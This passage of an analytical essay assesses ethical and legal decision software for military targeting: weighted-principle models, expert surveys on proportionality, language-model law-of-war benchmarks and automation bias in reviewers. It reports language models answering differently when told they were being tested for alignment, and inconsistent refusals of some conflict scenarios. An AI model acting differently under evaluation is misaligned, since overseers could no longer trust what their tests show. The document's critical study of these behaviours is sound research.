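| Metric of Evil, refitted to this survey | −0.244 | 37.8% |
| Military experts | −0.246 | 37.7% |
| All experts | −0.252 | 37.4% |
| Non-experts | −0.259 | 37.1% |
| Humanities experts | −0.260 | 37.0% |
| Random answers | −0.273 | 36.4% |
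| Model that considers only civilians | −0.378 | 31.1% |
| Model with equal weights | −0.644 | 17.8% |

The experts agreed with each other on 37.4 percent of answers. Random answers agreed with theirs 36.4 percent of the time, so expertise raised agreement by about one percentage point. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that the experts disagreed greatly. They suggest this was because they had designed each dilemma to force a hard choice.

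Most of the differences in the table are statistically significant according to the article, but its test is weak. It checks whether the averages would hold up if somebody divided the same 86 experts in every possible way. It can't show whether 86 other experts would give similar answers, which an army would want to know before using the weights.

The two models at the bottom of the table did badly because they produced so many ties. When each plan violates one principle and all principles weigh the same, every dilemma is a tie. The equal-weights model therefore gave "neither" for all six dilemmas and matched about 18 percent of the experts' answers, so the experts chose "neither" about that often. The civilians-only model favored one plan in the three dilemmas where the other violates the principle of sparing civilians, and the remaining three were ties.

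### Why beating the experts proves little

The fitted model's output matched the experts' judgments more often than the experts agreed with each other. This doesn't mean the model captured their shared moral sense better than any of them did, as a simple example shows.

Suppose 60 percent of experts prefer plan A and 40 percent prefer plan B. Two experts picked at random both choose A with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and both choose B with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so they agree 52 percent of the time. A model that always answers A agrees with a random expert 60 percent of the time. That is eight points more often than a second expert would, even though the model does no ethical reasoning, because it never gives the minority answer.

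The same arithmetic explains the Alabama result. In each dilemma, plan A violates the more heavily weighted principle, so the fitted model chooses plan B all six times. A program that ignored the dilemmas and printed "B" six times would have earned the same top score. On average, about 47 percent of the experts' answers were B, 35 percent were A and 18 percent were "neither". If every dilemma had split the experts this way, two of them would have agreed about 38 percent of the time, close to the observed 37 percent.

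When people disagree, a program can match their answers better than they match each other's by learning the most common answer. Richie, Grover and Tsui make this general point in a 2022 simulation study, *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, which *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) cites.

The researchers also judged the model on the same six dilemmas they had used to fit it, and held none back to see whether the model could predict the answers. They split the experts into halves, but this didn't make the test independent, because everyone's answers had helped to choose the weights.

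Even if the model matched the majority of experts on a new dilemma, that would not make it right. Reed and Jones accept that no physics equation or authoritative data source exists for such judgements, and treat expert opinion as the best available substitute. That is reasonable when experts mostly agree, but in the average dilemma here about 40 experts sided with the model, 31 chose the other plan and 15 saw no difference. A commander would probably learn more from those three numbers and the experts' reasons than from a recommendation of plan B.

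### What six dilemmas can tell us about the weights

The fitted weights don't show that necessity matters 65 percent as much as sparing civilians, because each dilemma sets one violated principle against one other, and the model's answer depends only on which weight is larger. Weights of 1.00, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 would have produced the same six answers, as would 1.00, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.01. The 625 combinations of weights contain only 75 different orders, counting ties, and combinations with the same order match the experts' answers equally well. Once the search had found the best order, any further small improvements can only have come from chance differences in how the program split the experts.

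The sizes of the weights start to matter when a plan violates more than one principle. Suppose plan A harms civilians and plan B violates both necessity and proportionality. With the fitted weights, A scores 1.00 and B scores 0.65 + 0.25, or 0.90, so the model chooses B. If the weight for necessity is raised from 0.65 to 0.80, the weights stay in the same order and fit the survey equally well, but B now scores 1.05 and the model chooses A. If necessity and proportionality can take any values between 0 and 1, with necessity the larger, the model chooses A for half of the possible pairs and B for the other half, and all of these pairs fit the survey equally well.

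The weight of zero for prospect of success has no firmer basis. Any number below 0.25 would have given the same answers, so the data show at most that this principle came last. Taking the zero literally would be dangerous. Suppose one plan for the depot has a 95 percent chance of stopping the shells, another has a 1 percent chance, and each would probably kill two people. A model with a weight of zero would ignore this difference in the chance of success, even though any deaths under the second plan would almost certainly achieve nothing.

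Even the order is uncertain. In an average dilemma, the model's side led by about nine votes among the 71 experts who chose a plan, which could easily happen by chance. Each pair of principles also appears in only one story, so the effect of the principles can't be separated from that of the plot.

Reed and colleagues also conclude that harm to civilians does not completely overshadow the other principles. The experts' disagreement supports this, since many of them chose plans that would harm civilians. But the fitted weights don't support it, because the model picks the plan that spares civilians in each of the three dilemmas where they are at stake. A rule that always put civilians first, and considered necessity only afterwards, would have given the same answers.

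### Seven hundred civilians, or seven

The border-village dilemma shows how the model handles quantities. Soldiers from the country of Purple have seized a village in a disputed province and won't let the residents leave. The respondent decides what Green, the country that controlled the province, should do. A ground assault on the village would cause about 700 civilian casualties and 65 military ones. An air strike on a base across the border would also force Purple to retreat, but would cause 5,000 military casualties, mostly on Purple's side. It would cause no civilian casualties, because Purple has evacuated the area. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and Purple would probably regard the strike as a dangerous escalation.

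The model records that the ground assault violates the principle of sparing civilians and that the air strike violates proportionality. The ground assault scores 1.00 and the air strike scores 0.25, so the model recommends the air strike.

Suppose the ground assault would cause seven civilian casualties instead of 700. If the assault still counts as a violation, the scores remain 1.00 and 0.25, and the model still recommends the air strike, which would cause 5,000 casualties. It would recommend the strike even if it caused 50,000. Many people who preferred the air strike in the original version would surely change their minds in at least one of these cases.

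The equation allows for degrees of violation, so a user could give the smaller assault a lower score. But the article supplies no scale. If 700 casualties count as a full violation and the score falls in proportion, the model switches to the ground assault below 175 civilian casualties. If the score instead falls with the square root of casualties, as in the best version of the Metric of Evil, the model switches below about 44. The survey gives no basis for choosing between these scales, because respondents saw only one set of numbers.

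One version of the Metric did respond to quantity. It kept all 27 kinds of harm, gave civilian deaths 30 percent of the weight and enemy deaths 2 percent, and set $D$ at 0.85. If every casualty is a death, all the harm is equally intended, and other damage is left out, this version switches to the ground assault when civilian deaths fall below roughly 200. Its results matched the experts' less closely than those of the version that ignored enemy deaths.

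So the researchers did not solve the hard part of the problem, which is deciding how many soldiers' deaths equal one civilian's. The exponent and the weights set that ratio in the Metric. In the newer model, whoever fills in the violation scores sets it, and may not realise they are doing so.

### The same weights in every situation

Both programs give a principle or a kind of harm the same weight in every situation. Reed and colleagues doubt that this is right, because self-defence may matter more than justice in one situation and less in another. They think separate weights for different kinds of situation might improve the model, but they expect that defining the kinds and finding weights for each would be very difficult.

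The difficulty is partly a lack of evidence. Six dilemmas are barely enough to rank four principles once, and ranking them separately for each of ten kinds of situation would take at least sixty. The categories would also have to be finer than "defence" or "counter-insurgency". At the depot, for example, the prospect of success matters a great deal if the trucks may be carrying flour, but hardly at all if analysts have watched soldiers unload shells.

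A lawyer reviewing a strike can adjust for the age of the intelligence without thinking about weights. If she hears that it is three weeks old, she starts to worry about whether the strike would achieve anything. The program would need a rule for old intelligence, written in advance, to make the same adjustment.

### Later work

More recent projects have mostly taken other approaches. Akay and colleagues' entropy-based method calculates weights from a simulation's results instead of people's answers. Kritz and Smith, in *Lethal Targeting through US Airpower*, again focus on consequences, but compare cases qualitatively to judge whether a killing would do a proportional amount of good.

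*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) simulates a proportionality assessment by a human operator, rated 0.50, and an AI agent, rated 0.40. The pair at first finds a lawful balance between military advantage and collateral damage, but loses it when the environment becomes very uncertain. Military advantage then falls below zero, partly because the model ties it to how much authority the team has. Destroying an ammunition depot cuts off the same number of shells whoever has the authority to order it, so a commander can't use the figure to judge what the strike is worth, though tying advantage to authority may be useful for studying teamwork.

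Other researchers steer language models with written instructions instead of weights. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) does this for military medical triage, the choice of whom to treat first. One instruction allows the model to break rules when following them would lead to a worse result. Another, on fairness, tells it to disregard personal relationships and social status. *ALIGN* (2025) gives an example with a thief and a person who tried to stop him. When instructed to attach great importance to moral desert, the model gave priority to the person who intervened. Such instructions are easier to understand than a weight of 0.65, but they don't specify how much worse the result must be to justify breaking a rule.

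Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, returned to fitting weights, but to the judgements of language models instead of people. He asked 20 models to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they would be to start a war. The probability of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost could each be low or high, and every model judged all 32 combinations ten times. Because the five factors vary independently, this design makes it possible to estimate how much each one affects the answer, which the Alabama dilemmas did not.

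Probability of success had the largest effect in 17 of the 20 models. Chupilkin then repeated the experiment with one extra sentence telling the models they were being tested for alignment with human values. Average willingness fell from about 21 to 7, and civilian victims became the largest factor in 12 models, mainly because success and domestic support lost influence. The evidence that the models gave civilian victims more weight was weak. As Chupilkin notes, "low" and "high" also can't show how a model responds to the number of casualties, so the problem of 700 or seven remains.

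None of these works repeats the Alabama survey with more dilemmas. A useful follow-up study could use Chupilkin's design, put the questions to people who review military plans, and replace "low" and "high" with actual casualty figures. It might show whether experienced reviewers agree on a range of weights, but it couldn't show that the range is morally right. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* similarly acknowledges that benchmarks for language models can't settle questions of moral responsibility or human dignity.

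### Choosing weights to suit the plan

Reed and colleagues warn that someone could manipulate the weights to justify a questionable plan, and their own results show how easy this would be. In the example where one plan harms civilians and the other violates both necessity and proportionality, a planner who wants the first plan only has to raise the weight of necessity from 0.65 to 0.80. The planner could then truthfully defend the new weights by saying that they match the experts exactly as well as the published ones.

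The designers of the Metric tried to prevent this by stopping users from changing the weights and requiring both plans in a comparison to use the same ones. These rules are sensible, but the user still controls the inputs. Reed and Jones admit that an analyst could, consciously or not, put a personal bias into the categories and then cite the program's result as justification. Calling a major treaty violation minor, or describing an intended harm as merely anticipated, is enough. With a language model, adding one sentence to the input might have the same effect.

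A staff could also leave out a better plan. Both Alabama programs compare only the options they receive. One survey respondent said that much better options often came to mind.

Several safeguards seem worth trying, though they would use up some of the manpower the Metric was meant to save. An office outside the planning staff could set the weights and define what counts as a violation before anyone knows which plans they will apply to. The legal check should come first, so that a good score can't get an unlawful attack approved. The program could also test every set of weights that fits the evidence equally well and report whether its recommendation stays the same. In the example with the two violations, it would report that half of the possible pairs of weights favour one plan and half favour the other.

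The program should also keep a record of every run, including those whose results the staff rejected. An investigator could then see, for example, that the staff ran the comparison nine times with slightly different inputs before the ground assault came out ahead.

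## How could one tell that the software judges well?

Testing the software's judgment requires correct answers to compare it with, and these exist for some parts of a review. An examiner can check whether the clinic near the depot is on the no-strike list, and someone can count the people who sleep there. But there is no answer to look up for whether stopping the shells justifies two expected deaths, so an examiner can only ask experienced people. The Alabama researchers did this, and their experts agreed with each other barely more often than they would have by chance.

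An armed force could judge the software by how often it agrees with experts, whether it follows clear rules, and whether fewer people are harmed when staffs use it. How much the force can learn from each standard depends on the task.

| Task | Agreement with experts | Obedience to clear rules | Less harm in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the facts | Weak test, since experts may share a wrong map | No test, since the examiner supplies the facts | Good test, if someone later establishes who was there |
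| Checking the rules | Useful where a rule needs interpretation and lawyers agree on it | Good test | Weak test, since lawful strikes also kill civilians |
| Weighing harms against aims | Catches extreme answers | No test | Partial test, since someone must still judge what the attack was worth |
| Deciding and answering | No test | Shows only whether the right person approved | No test |

### How many deaths experts would accept

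Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues (2020), in *Unreliable protection*, tested how far experts agree about proportionality. They questioned 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public. *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, 2019), a Hebrew report on the same experiment, gives the full design.

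All participants read about two planned or past attacks, one on an enemy's main headquarters and one on a fairly small air base. Because people often confuse proportionality with the duty to look for alternatives, the text said that there was no less harmful way to gain the same advantage. Participants who considered the target legitimate could allow the attack only if it endangered no civilians, allow it almost regardless of how many civilians it would kill, or give the highest number of civilian deaths they would accept. They could also say that they had no reasoned answer.

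The academics and officers mostly named a number, while the public divided fairly evenly among the three substantive answers. The table shows the median number of deaths each group would accept and the range covering the middle half of the answers.

| Group | Headquarters | Small air base |
|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 (50 to 500) | 50 (15 to 100) |
| Officers | 50 (30 to 200) | 50 (20 to 100) |
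| American public | 47.5 (10 to 100) | 40 (12 to 100) |

For the headquarters, a quarter of these academics would have accepted no more than 50 deaths, and another quarter would have accepted 500 or more. The mean answer was 2,027 because a few gave very large numbers.

The researchers would have called a group fairly reliable if the middle half of its answers spanned a range no greater than its median answer. They divided the academics and officers by nationality, and no group met this standard for either target. Non-American academics came closest, with a range 1.15 times their median for the headquarters. American officers were furthest away, at 5.43 times. Answers differed little between lawyers and philosophers, or between officers with and without combat experience. Nationality mattered more, with Israeli officers accepting fewer civilian deaths than American ones, as the Israel Democracy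 Institute's *Study Reveals* also reports.

These results make it hard to grade a program's answers. If an examiner accepts any number in the middle half of the academics' answers, a program can allow either 50 or 500 deaths at the headquarters and pass. If the examiner accepts a much narrower range, most of the experts would fail too. The examiner can still fail a program that allows 50,000 deaths to destroy a small air base. Statman and colleagues say that experts agree on such extreme cases, but most attacks fall between the extremes.

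Some of the disagreement may be about facts. Mordechai Kremnitzer, a law professor who replied to Statman and colleagues in their report, attributes it partly to different estimates of the military advantage. He suggests expressing the advantage in lives saved where possible. This would be easy at the depot, where the shelling kills about one resident a day. Experts who knew this might agree more closely than people who knew only that the target was a headquarters. The experiment would be worth repeating with that much detail.

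Amichai Cohen, another law professor who replied, thinks the search for a number is a mistake. He points out that international criminal courts have convicted few people of breaching proportionality, and only where the attackers had also failed to take every precaution. He would ask whether the commander gathered the available intelligence, planned to reduce the harm, warned civilians where possible and investigated afterwards. An examiner can check most of this. On this view, a program that reminds the staff to check on the clinic is doing well, even if it does not assess how many deaths are too many.

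A later article, *In Bello Proportionality*, argues that the disagreement casts serious doubt on whether experts can give practical guidance. It suggests understanding proportionality through virtue ethics, the approach behind the St Andrews questions for planners. If that is right, examiners should look at how a commander deliberates, and matching a panel's median would show very little about whether the software judges well.

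### Tests that need no right answers

Statman and colleagues also measured whether people accepted more deaths for a more valuable target, which an examiner can test without knowing how many deaths are acceptable. On average, the academics and officers accepted more deaths for the more valuable target, although the officers' median was the same for both targets. The public did not reliably accept more.

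The study also tested whether irrelevant details changed the answers. Some participants first judged an attack that would kill 30 civilians, and seeing this number influenced the answers of the academics and the public. The order of the two targets also affected the academics' answers. The study found no such effects among the officers.

The same tests would work on software. If an attack would stop twice as many shells and nothing else changes, the program shouldn't accept fewer deaths. Moving the clinic closer to the depot shouldn't make the bombing more acceptable, and replacing "residents" with "people who live there" shouldn't change the answer. A program that fails these tests is unreliable whatever the right answer is, though one that passes could still be consistently wrong.

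No test of language models on the law of war published in 2025 or 2026 seems to measure whether answers stay the same when the questions are reworded. This is a serious gap, because in Chupilkin's experiment, adding one sentence about an alignment test made models much less willing to start a war. That sentence did more than change the wording, but the information it added was irrelevant to the merits of the war.

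### Language models and the law of war

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine language models 136 scenarios from wars since 1945, with the names and places disguised. Each model recommended a course of action. Three other experts' roles were separate from the models' roles: three experts in military law wrote checklists of legal requirements, and three language models used the checklists to mark the recommendations. A model's compliance score is the share of legal constraints it respected.

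| Models | Compliance score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% |
| Three large open models | 75.6% to 82.2% |
| Three small models that run on a laptop | 31.0% to 38.5% |

Li and colleagues tested these models in early 2026, and the leading companies have since produced stronger ones, so the scores don't show what the best current model would do. The small models' failures may matter for longer, because a command post that loses its network might have only a laptop to run a model on. Those models often approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected. When the researchers compressed one to run with less memory, its score fell from 31.0 to 7.5 percent.

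The scores leave out questions that a model refused to answer. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4 percent of the scenarios. All three commercial models refused the scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused the equally violent ones from the former Soviet region. A headquarters could therefore find that its assistant answers questions about one war but refuses similar questions about another.

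About 57 percent of the violations involved protected sites, indiscriminate attacks on civilians or restricted weapons, where the rules are fairly clear. Another 38 percent involved disproportionate force, for which the experts' checklist compares expected advantage with expected harm using established precedents. But if courts have never convicted anyone for excessive harm alone, there are few such precedents, and three other experts might have written a different checklist. The marks for obeying clear rules are therefore more trustworthy than those for proportionality.

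To check the markers, Li and colleagues had five models judge whether 27 recommendations were lawful, then compared the verdicts with those of human experts. This small experiment is closer to ethical review than the main one, because the models had to find what was wrong with a given plan. The models agreed with the experts 71.1 percent of the time using their own judgement and 88.9 percent of the time using the experts' checklists.

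The published percentages imply that 14 of the 27 recommendations were unlawful, so the five models had 70 chances in total to catch a violation. They missed 26 without the checklists and 11 with them. Those 11 misses would matter to a lawyer who relied on such a model, and 27 cases are too few to estimate the miss rate precisely. All three models that marked the answers in the main experiment were also among the nine being tested, which is another reason not to read much into small differences between the highest-scoring models.

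Making the models reason before they answered raised their compliance by 3.8 percentage points on average. Li and colleagues found that most violations came from failing to notice a legal constraint, and they suggest telling a model to list three constraints before making a recommendation. Listing constraints can't help if the file omits a relevant fact, such as the presence of a clinic.

They also removed information or added contradictory reports. When 40 percent of the tactical details conflicted, Claude's "decision quality" fell from 0.84 to 0.48. Models often picked one report and ignored the other. Decision quality covers the choice of targets, the use of forces, timing and the safety of one's own troops, but not whether civilians are spared, so the drop doesn't show how conflicting information affects obedience to the law.

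Testing a model with a single question may not reveal how its judgment changes over repeated use. In an older experiment, *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 directed forces through 90 simulated crises of several turns each. Llama chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian objects per simulation, and Gemini chose 0.90. The models' average tolerance for civilian casualties, on a simulated scale, rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Newer models have replaced all three, but it is worth testing them for the same rise because a headquarters would use an assistant for weeks.

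Tests in other fields of law suggest that an overall score can hide a serious weakness. In *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs*, Thais, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) worked with human rights lawyers to test models on spotting issues, applying rules and proposing remedies. Overall accuracy ranged from 33.9 to 57.7 percent, but accuracy on individual tasks ranged from 2.5 to 77.4 percent. Human rights law differs from the law of war, so these numbers don't apply to reviews of military plans and targets.

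### Measuring how hard a case is

The ASIMOV programme, which the Pentagon's research agency DARPA announced in January 2024, aims to rate both the ethical difficulty of a military situation and how ready an autonomous system is to act in it. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Wanted* notes that the programme develops benchmarks and doesn't build the systems. Its scale is modelled on the technology readiness level, which engineers have used since the 1970s to rate how close an invention is to practical use. Keller, in *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*, describes a plan of two phases over 24 months.

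In December 2024, DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts. ExecutiveGov (2024) lists the recipients as CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX Technology Research Center, SAAB, Systems & Technology Research, and the University of New South Wales, which works with Arizona State University. An ethics, law and society group advises them.

One published paper, *REBAR* by Diller, Barnes and colleagues (2026), probably comes from this programme. They acknowledge DARPA funding, and several of them work for Kitware, though they don't mention ASIMOV. They broke five Pentagon principles, such as reliability and traceability, into 135 things that a simulation can measure, then tested a simulated drone that searched for military equipment, such as a mobile radar, in 215 variations of the scene.

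The drone identified vehicles and people well and usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets near bystanders when it should have held back, even in easy conditions, a failure that a test of mission success alone would have missed. Diller and colleagues conclude that nobody should deploy it where bystanders are likely.

The proposed measure of ethical difficulty is less convincing. In the example of spotting a vehicle, difficulty depends on the time of day, rain, fog and the drone's altitude. These factors make it harder to find the facts, but they don't capture how hard it is to decide whether to bomb a depot next to a clinic when everyone can see both clearly.

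The difficulty of a scene equals the rating of its *easiest* factor. In the example, the thickest fog rates 100 and no rain rates 10, so a flight in the thickest fog without rain has a difficulty of 10. This is cautious when a drone succeeds, because the drone gets little credit for it. But if a commander used the number to decide whether a drone was ready for tonight's flight, a very hard flight would look easy. Using the rating of the hardest factor would be safer.

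Failure can also raise the score. For each run, the program takes the lowest difficulty among the measurements that the drone passed, and records the share it passed as "confidence". The paper gives this example:

| Run | Difficulty 30 | Difficulty 50 | Difficulty 80 | Score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pass | Pass | Pass | 30 | 100% |
| 2 | Fail | Pass | Pass | 50 | 67% |
| Average | | | | 40 | 83% |

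If the drone had passed everything in both runs, its average score would have been 30. Because it failed the easiest measurement once, its score is 40. The lower confidence reflects the failure, so the two numbers make sense together, but an official who saw only the score would prefer the worse drone.

With a sound measure of difficulty, software in a headquarters could still send hard cases to experienced reviewers and easy ones to a quick check, which might save staff time without letting the program make the decision. But a depot beside an unlisted clinic would look like an easy case. Diller and colleagues also say that breaking principles down into measurements is highly labour-intensive and needs experts in both robotics and the military task.

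### Whether fewer people come to harm

Counting harm avoids the argument about whose opinion is right, but a single strike is weak evidence, because its outcome depends on luck as well as the quality of the decision. Investigators are supposed to ignore the outcome, but they may find that hard. In *Outcome Bias and Expertise*, Broude and Levy (2019) designed an experiment to test laypeople, legal experts and people with field experience for bias when they make and review such decisions.

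Casualty totals for a whole campaign are also misleading. The Lieber Institute's *What Aggregate Civilian-Combatant Ratios Tell Us, And What They Don’t* explains that they depend on where the fighting happens, how civilians move, what the enemy does and how people report deaths. A campaign in the desert will usually kill fewer civilians than one in a city, whatever software the staff uses.

A fair comparison would assign the software at random to some of the targets in the same campaign. Suppose that 5 percent of strikes without the software hit a civilian site that the staff had failed to identify, and that the software halves this rate. An armed force would need about 900 strikes with the software and 900 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference with the usual statistical test. A large air campaign reaches that number within days. Finding out who was in the buildings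 is harder and requires good records of civilian harm.

The comparison should also count the number of strikes. If software reduces the average from 2 civilian deaths per strike to 1.5, but the commander then approves 40 strikes a day instead of 20, daily deaths rise from 40 to 60. The extra strikes might shorten the war or stop more shelling, so somebody still has to weigh the deaths against what the strikes achieved before concluding that the decisions got worse.

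### Testing the people as well

Defenders of the software can reply that critics hold it to a standard nobody applies to people. Judge advocates pass law exams, but published tests of how accurately working reviewers judge targets seem to be rare. Statman and colleagues gave their participants invented cases, and the trainee officers who had to tell cameras from weapons watched short videos. Neither experiment shows how often a real targeting staff is wrong.

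This reply is a good reason to test both the program and human reviewers. An armed force could take old target files from cases where investigators later established the facts, and give them to the program, to a team of reviewers, and to a team using the program. If the program misses one protected site in ten and the reviewers miss two in ten, critics can't object to the program merely because it makes mistakes.

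A program that is as accurate as one lawyer may still be much worse than the team it would replace, because lawyers can catch each other's mistakes. If two lawyers each miss 10 percent of problems and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss only 1 percent. Real lawyers share training and rely on the same intelligence, so together they would miss more than that. But a second copy of the same program, given the same file, will usually miss what the first one missed.

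## Does the person who approves the result still judge?

Under all three views, a person in the headquarters still formally approves the strike. Whether that person judges the strike or only signs for it depends on their time, access to independent information, alternatives and freedom to refuse.

An officer who has to approve the night attack on the suspected ammunition depot needs enough time to read the file and at least one source that hasn't passed through the software, such as the original drone video or a telephone number for the district health office. If she has an hour but only the program's summary, all she can do is reread it. She also has to know that the force could ambush the trucks or wait ten days instead, and she must be able to say no without damaging her career.

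Software can remove alternatives before the officer makes her decision. A contributor to War on the Rocks, a website on military strategy, describes a "triage trap" in which AI determines which options a commander sees. If the screen offers only "approve" and "reject", the officer can accept two probable deaths or let the shelling continue, but she can't choose the ambush. Nadibaidze and colleagues are similarly wary of the term "decision support" because it implies that the software helps a person decide, when it can also leave the person with less to decide.

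### How readily people follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own evidence should raise doubt. It can lead to errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, for instance by approving a strike on a clinic that the program has labelled a depot. It can also lead to errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the program gave no warning. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine.

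Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, recall two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people, partly because the automated system made an error and crews were used to leaving it on its automatic settings. To find out who defers to AI, they tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants judged from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They completed five practice rounds and then ten test rounds, in which they had seven or ten seconds and could not see the whole aircraft.

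Participants answered first, and in most rounds they then received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and made the advice right or wrong at random.

Participants changed their answers in about 23 percent of the rounds in which they received advice. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20 percent for people who knew the least about AI, 25 percent for people with moderate knowledge and 16 percent for those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it, and that more knowledge corrects this overconfidence.

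But changing an answer is a mistake only if the first answer was better. In the practice rounds, with no time limit and nothing hidden, participants got an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five right, compared with the 2.5 expected from tossing a coin. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice, so these results don't show who relied on AI too much.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a later experiment that counted participants' mistakes. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy, took the same test. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people from the original survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university, using only the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

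| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in the practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of easy rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row is the most useful because it counts only the rounds where the advice was wrong. It also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and knowledge of AI. The cadets' figure is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4.4 to 12.1 percent, but the cadets clearly did better than the civilians.

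Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may be the reason, though they say they can't prove it. Their analysis gives some grounds for doubt, because people who knew more about AI were no less likely to make these mistakes after the researchers accounted for the difference between cadets and civilians. West Point also selects its students, and the civilians took the test three years earlier.

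The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested, and in 4.6 percent when it was described as still in testing. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made almost no difference. The researchers take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the label had no connection with whether the advice was right in the experiment, though in ordinary life it would be sensible to prefer a tested adviser. An officer in a headquarters would get such assurances about software from the company that sells it or the office that bought it, and the cadets' behaviour suggests she would act on them.

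The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds, far more often than they followed wrong advice. This comparison is probably misleading, because participants who had already given the right answer, and had no reason to switch when the AI agreed, seem to count as rejecting its advice. The number of rounds in the calculation is about what one would expect if it included every easy round with AI advice, including those.

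Algorithm aversion is still a problem. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the cruiser USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting a correct identification by the ship's combat system. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people who answer quiz questions with AI, cites a 2025 review which found that people under-rely on AI more often than they over-rely on it, although this depends on the setting.

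The cadets' task differed from approving strikes in ways that may limit how far their results apply. The cadets could see the wing, whereas an approving officer may have only what the program has collected. They lost nothing by rejecting advice, and they judged ten aircraft, not hundreds of targets over several weeks. The test also couldn't detect errors of omission. Kahn and colleagues call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. But the Australian trainee officers who watched videos with correct and incorrect labels had taken a similar test in 2024, and the labels had no significant effect on them. Both experiments tested people at the start of their careers, and Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating theirs with sergeants and with mid-career and late-career officers.

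Better software may make its users less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors from relying too heavily on automation when its accuracy was consistent than when it varied. An officer who has seen 300 correct recommendations has little reason to check the next one against the original video.

An accurate program can lead to fewer deaths even if the officer who approves its targets has stopped judging them. Suppose one program is wrong about 50 targets in 1,000, and an alert officer catches 90 percent of the mistakes, so five get through. Another is wrong about only one target in 1,000, and an officer who trusts it completely misses that one. The danger is that the second officer will go on approving targets as before when conditions change and the program becomes less accurate, for instance because the war moves to a city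 where the maps are old.

### What happens to the minutes

A headquarters can calculate how much time its reviewers have for each target. If $R$ reviewers each work $h$ minutes a day on $N$ nominated targets, the average is:

$$t = \frac{R \times h}{N}$$

Suppose ten reviewers work eight hours a day on 50 nominations. New software then increases the nominations tenfold, and the force halves the number of reviewers because it expects the software to save work. These figures are invented.

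| | Before | Ten times the nominations | Half the reviewers as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominations per day | 50 | 500 | 500 |
| Reviewers | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Minutes of review available | 4,800 | 4,800 | 2,400 |
| Minutes per target | 96 | 9.6 | 4.8 |

Everyone who examines the target shares those minutes. At first an analyst, a lawyer and a civilian-protection specialist could each spend about half an hour on it, but at the end they have about a minute and a half each, which may be enough to read the first page of the file. A single commander who approves every target during an eight-hour shift then has 58 seconds per target instead of 9.6 minutes, however many reviewers there are.

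Mistaken strikes can increase faster than the number of targets nominated. Suppose the software is wrong about 2 percent of its nominations, and reviewers catch 80 percent of the mistakes when they have 96 minutes but only 40 percent when they have 4.8 minutes. With 50 nominations a day, one is wrong, and reviewers approve a mistaken strike about every five days. With 500 nominations a day, ten are wrong and reviewers approve six of them. Ten times as many nominations therefore lead to 30 times as many mistaken strikes. To return to one every five days without adding reviewers, the headquarters would need software that is wrong about 0.07 percent of the time.

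Reviewers don't have to divide their time equally. If 450 of the nominations are tanks in open desert and take one minute each, the five reviewers can spend 39 minutes on each of the other 50. This is sensible, but someone has to pick out the 50 difficult cases. If a clinic is missing from every list, a depot beside it will probably be among the 450.

An officer with 58 seconds per target has to rely on the program, even if she has no automation bias. Her commander made that choice for her by accepting 500 nominations a day. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, is therefore only partly right to argue that the main risks of military AI come from how people use it and sometimes rely on it too much.

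Figures from real campaigns are harder to interpret. American forces reportedly carried out 1,000 strikes in 24 hours in Iran, which the contributor to War on the Rocks converts to about 86 seconds per decision. But that is the average interval between strikes, and nobody measured how long an approval took. Twenty teams working in parallel would have had nearly half an hour per target, and planners may have prepared many of the targets weeks earlier.

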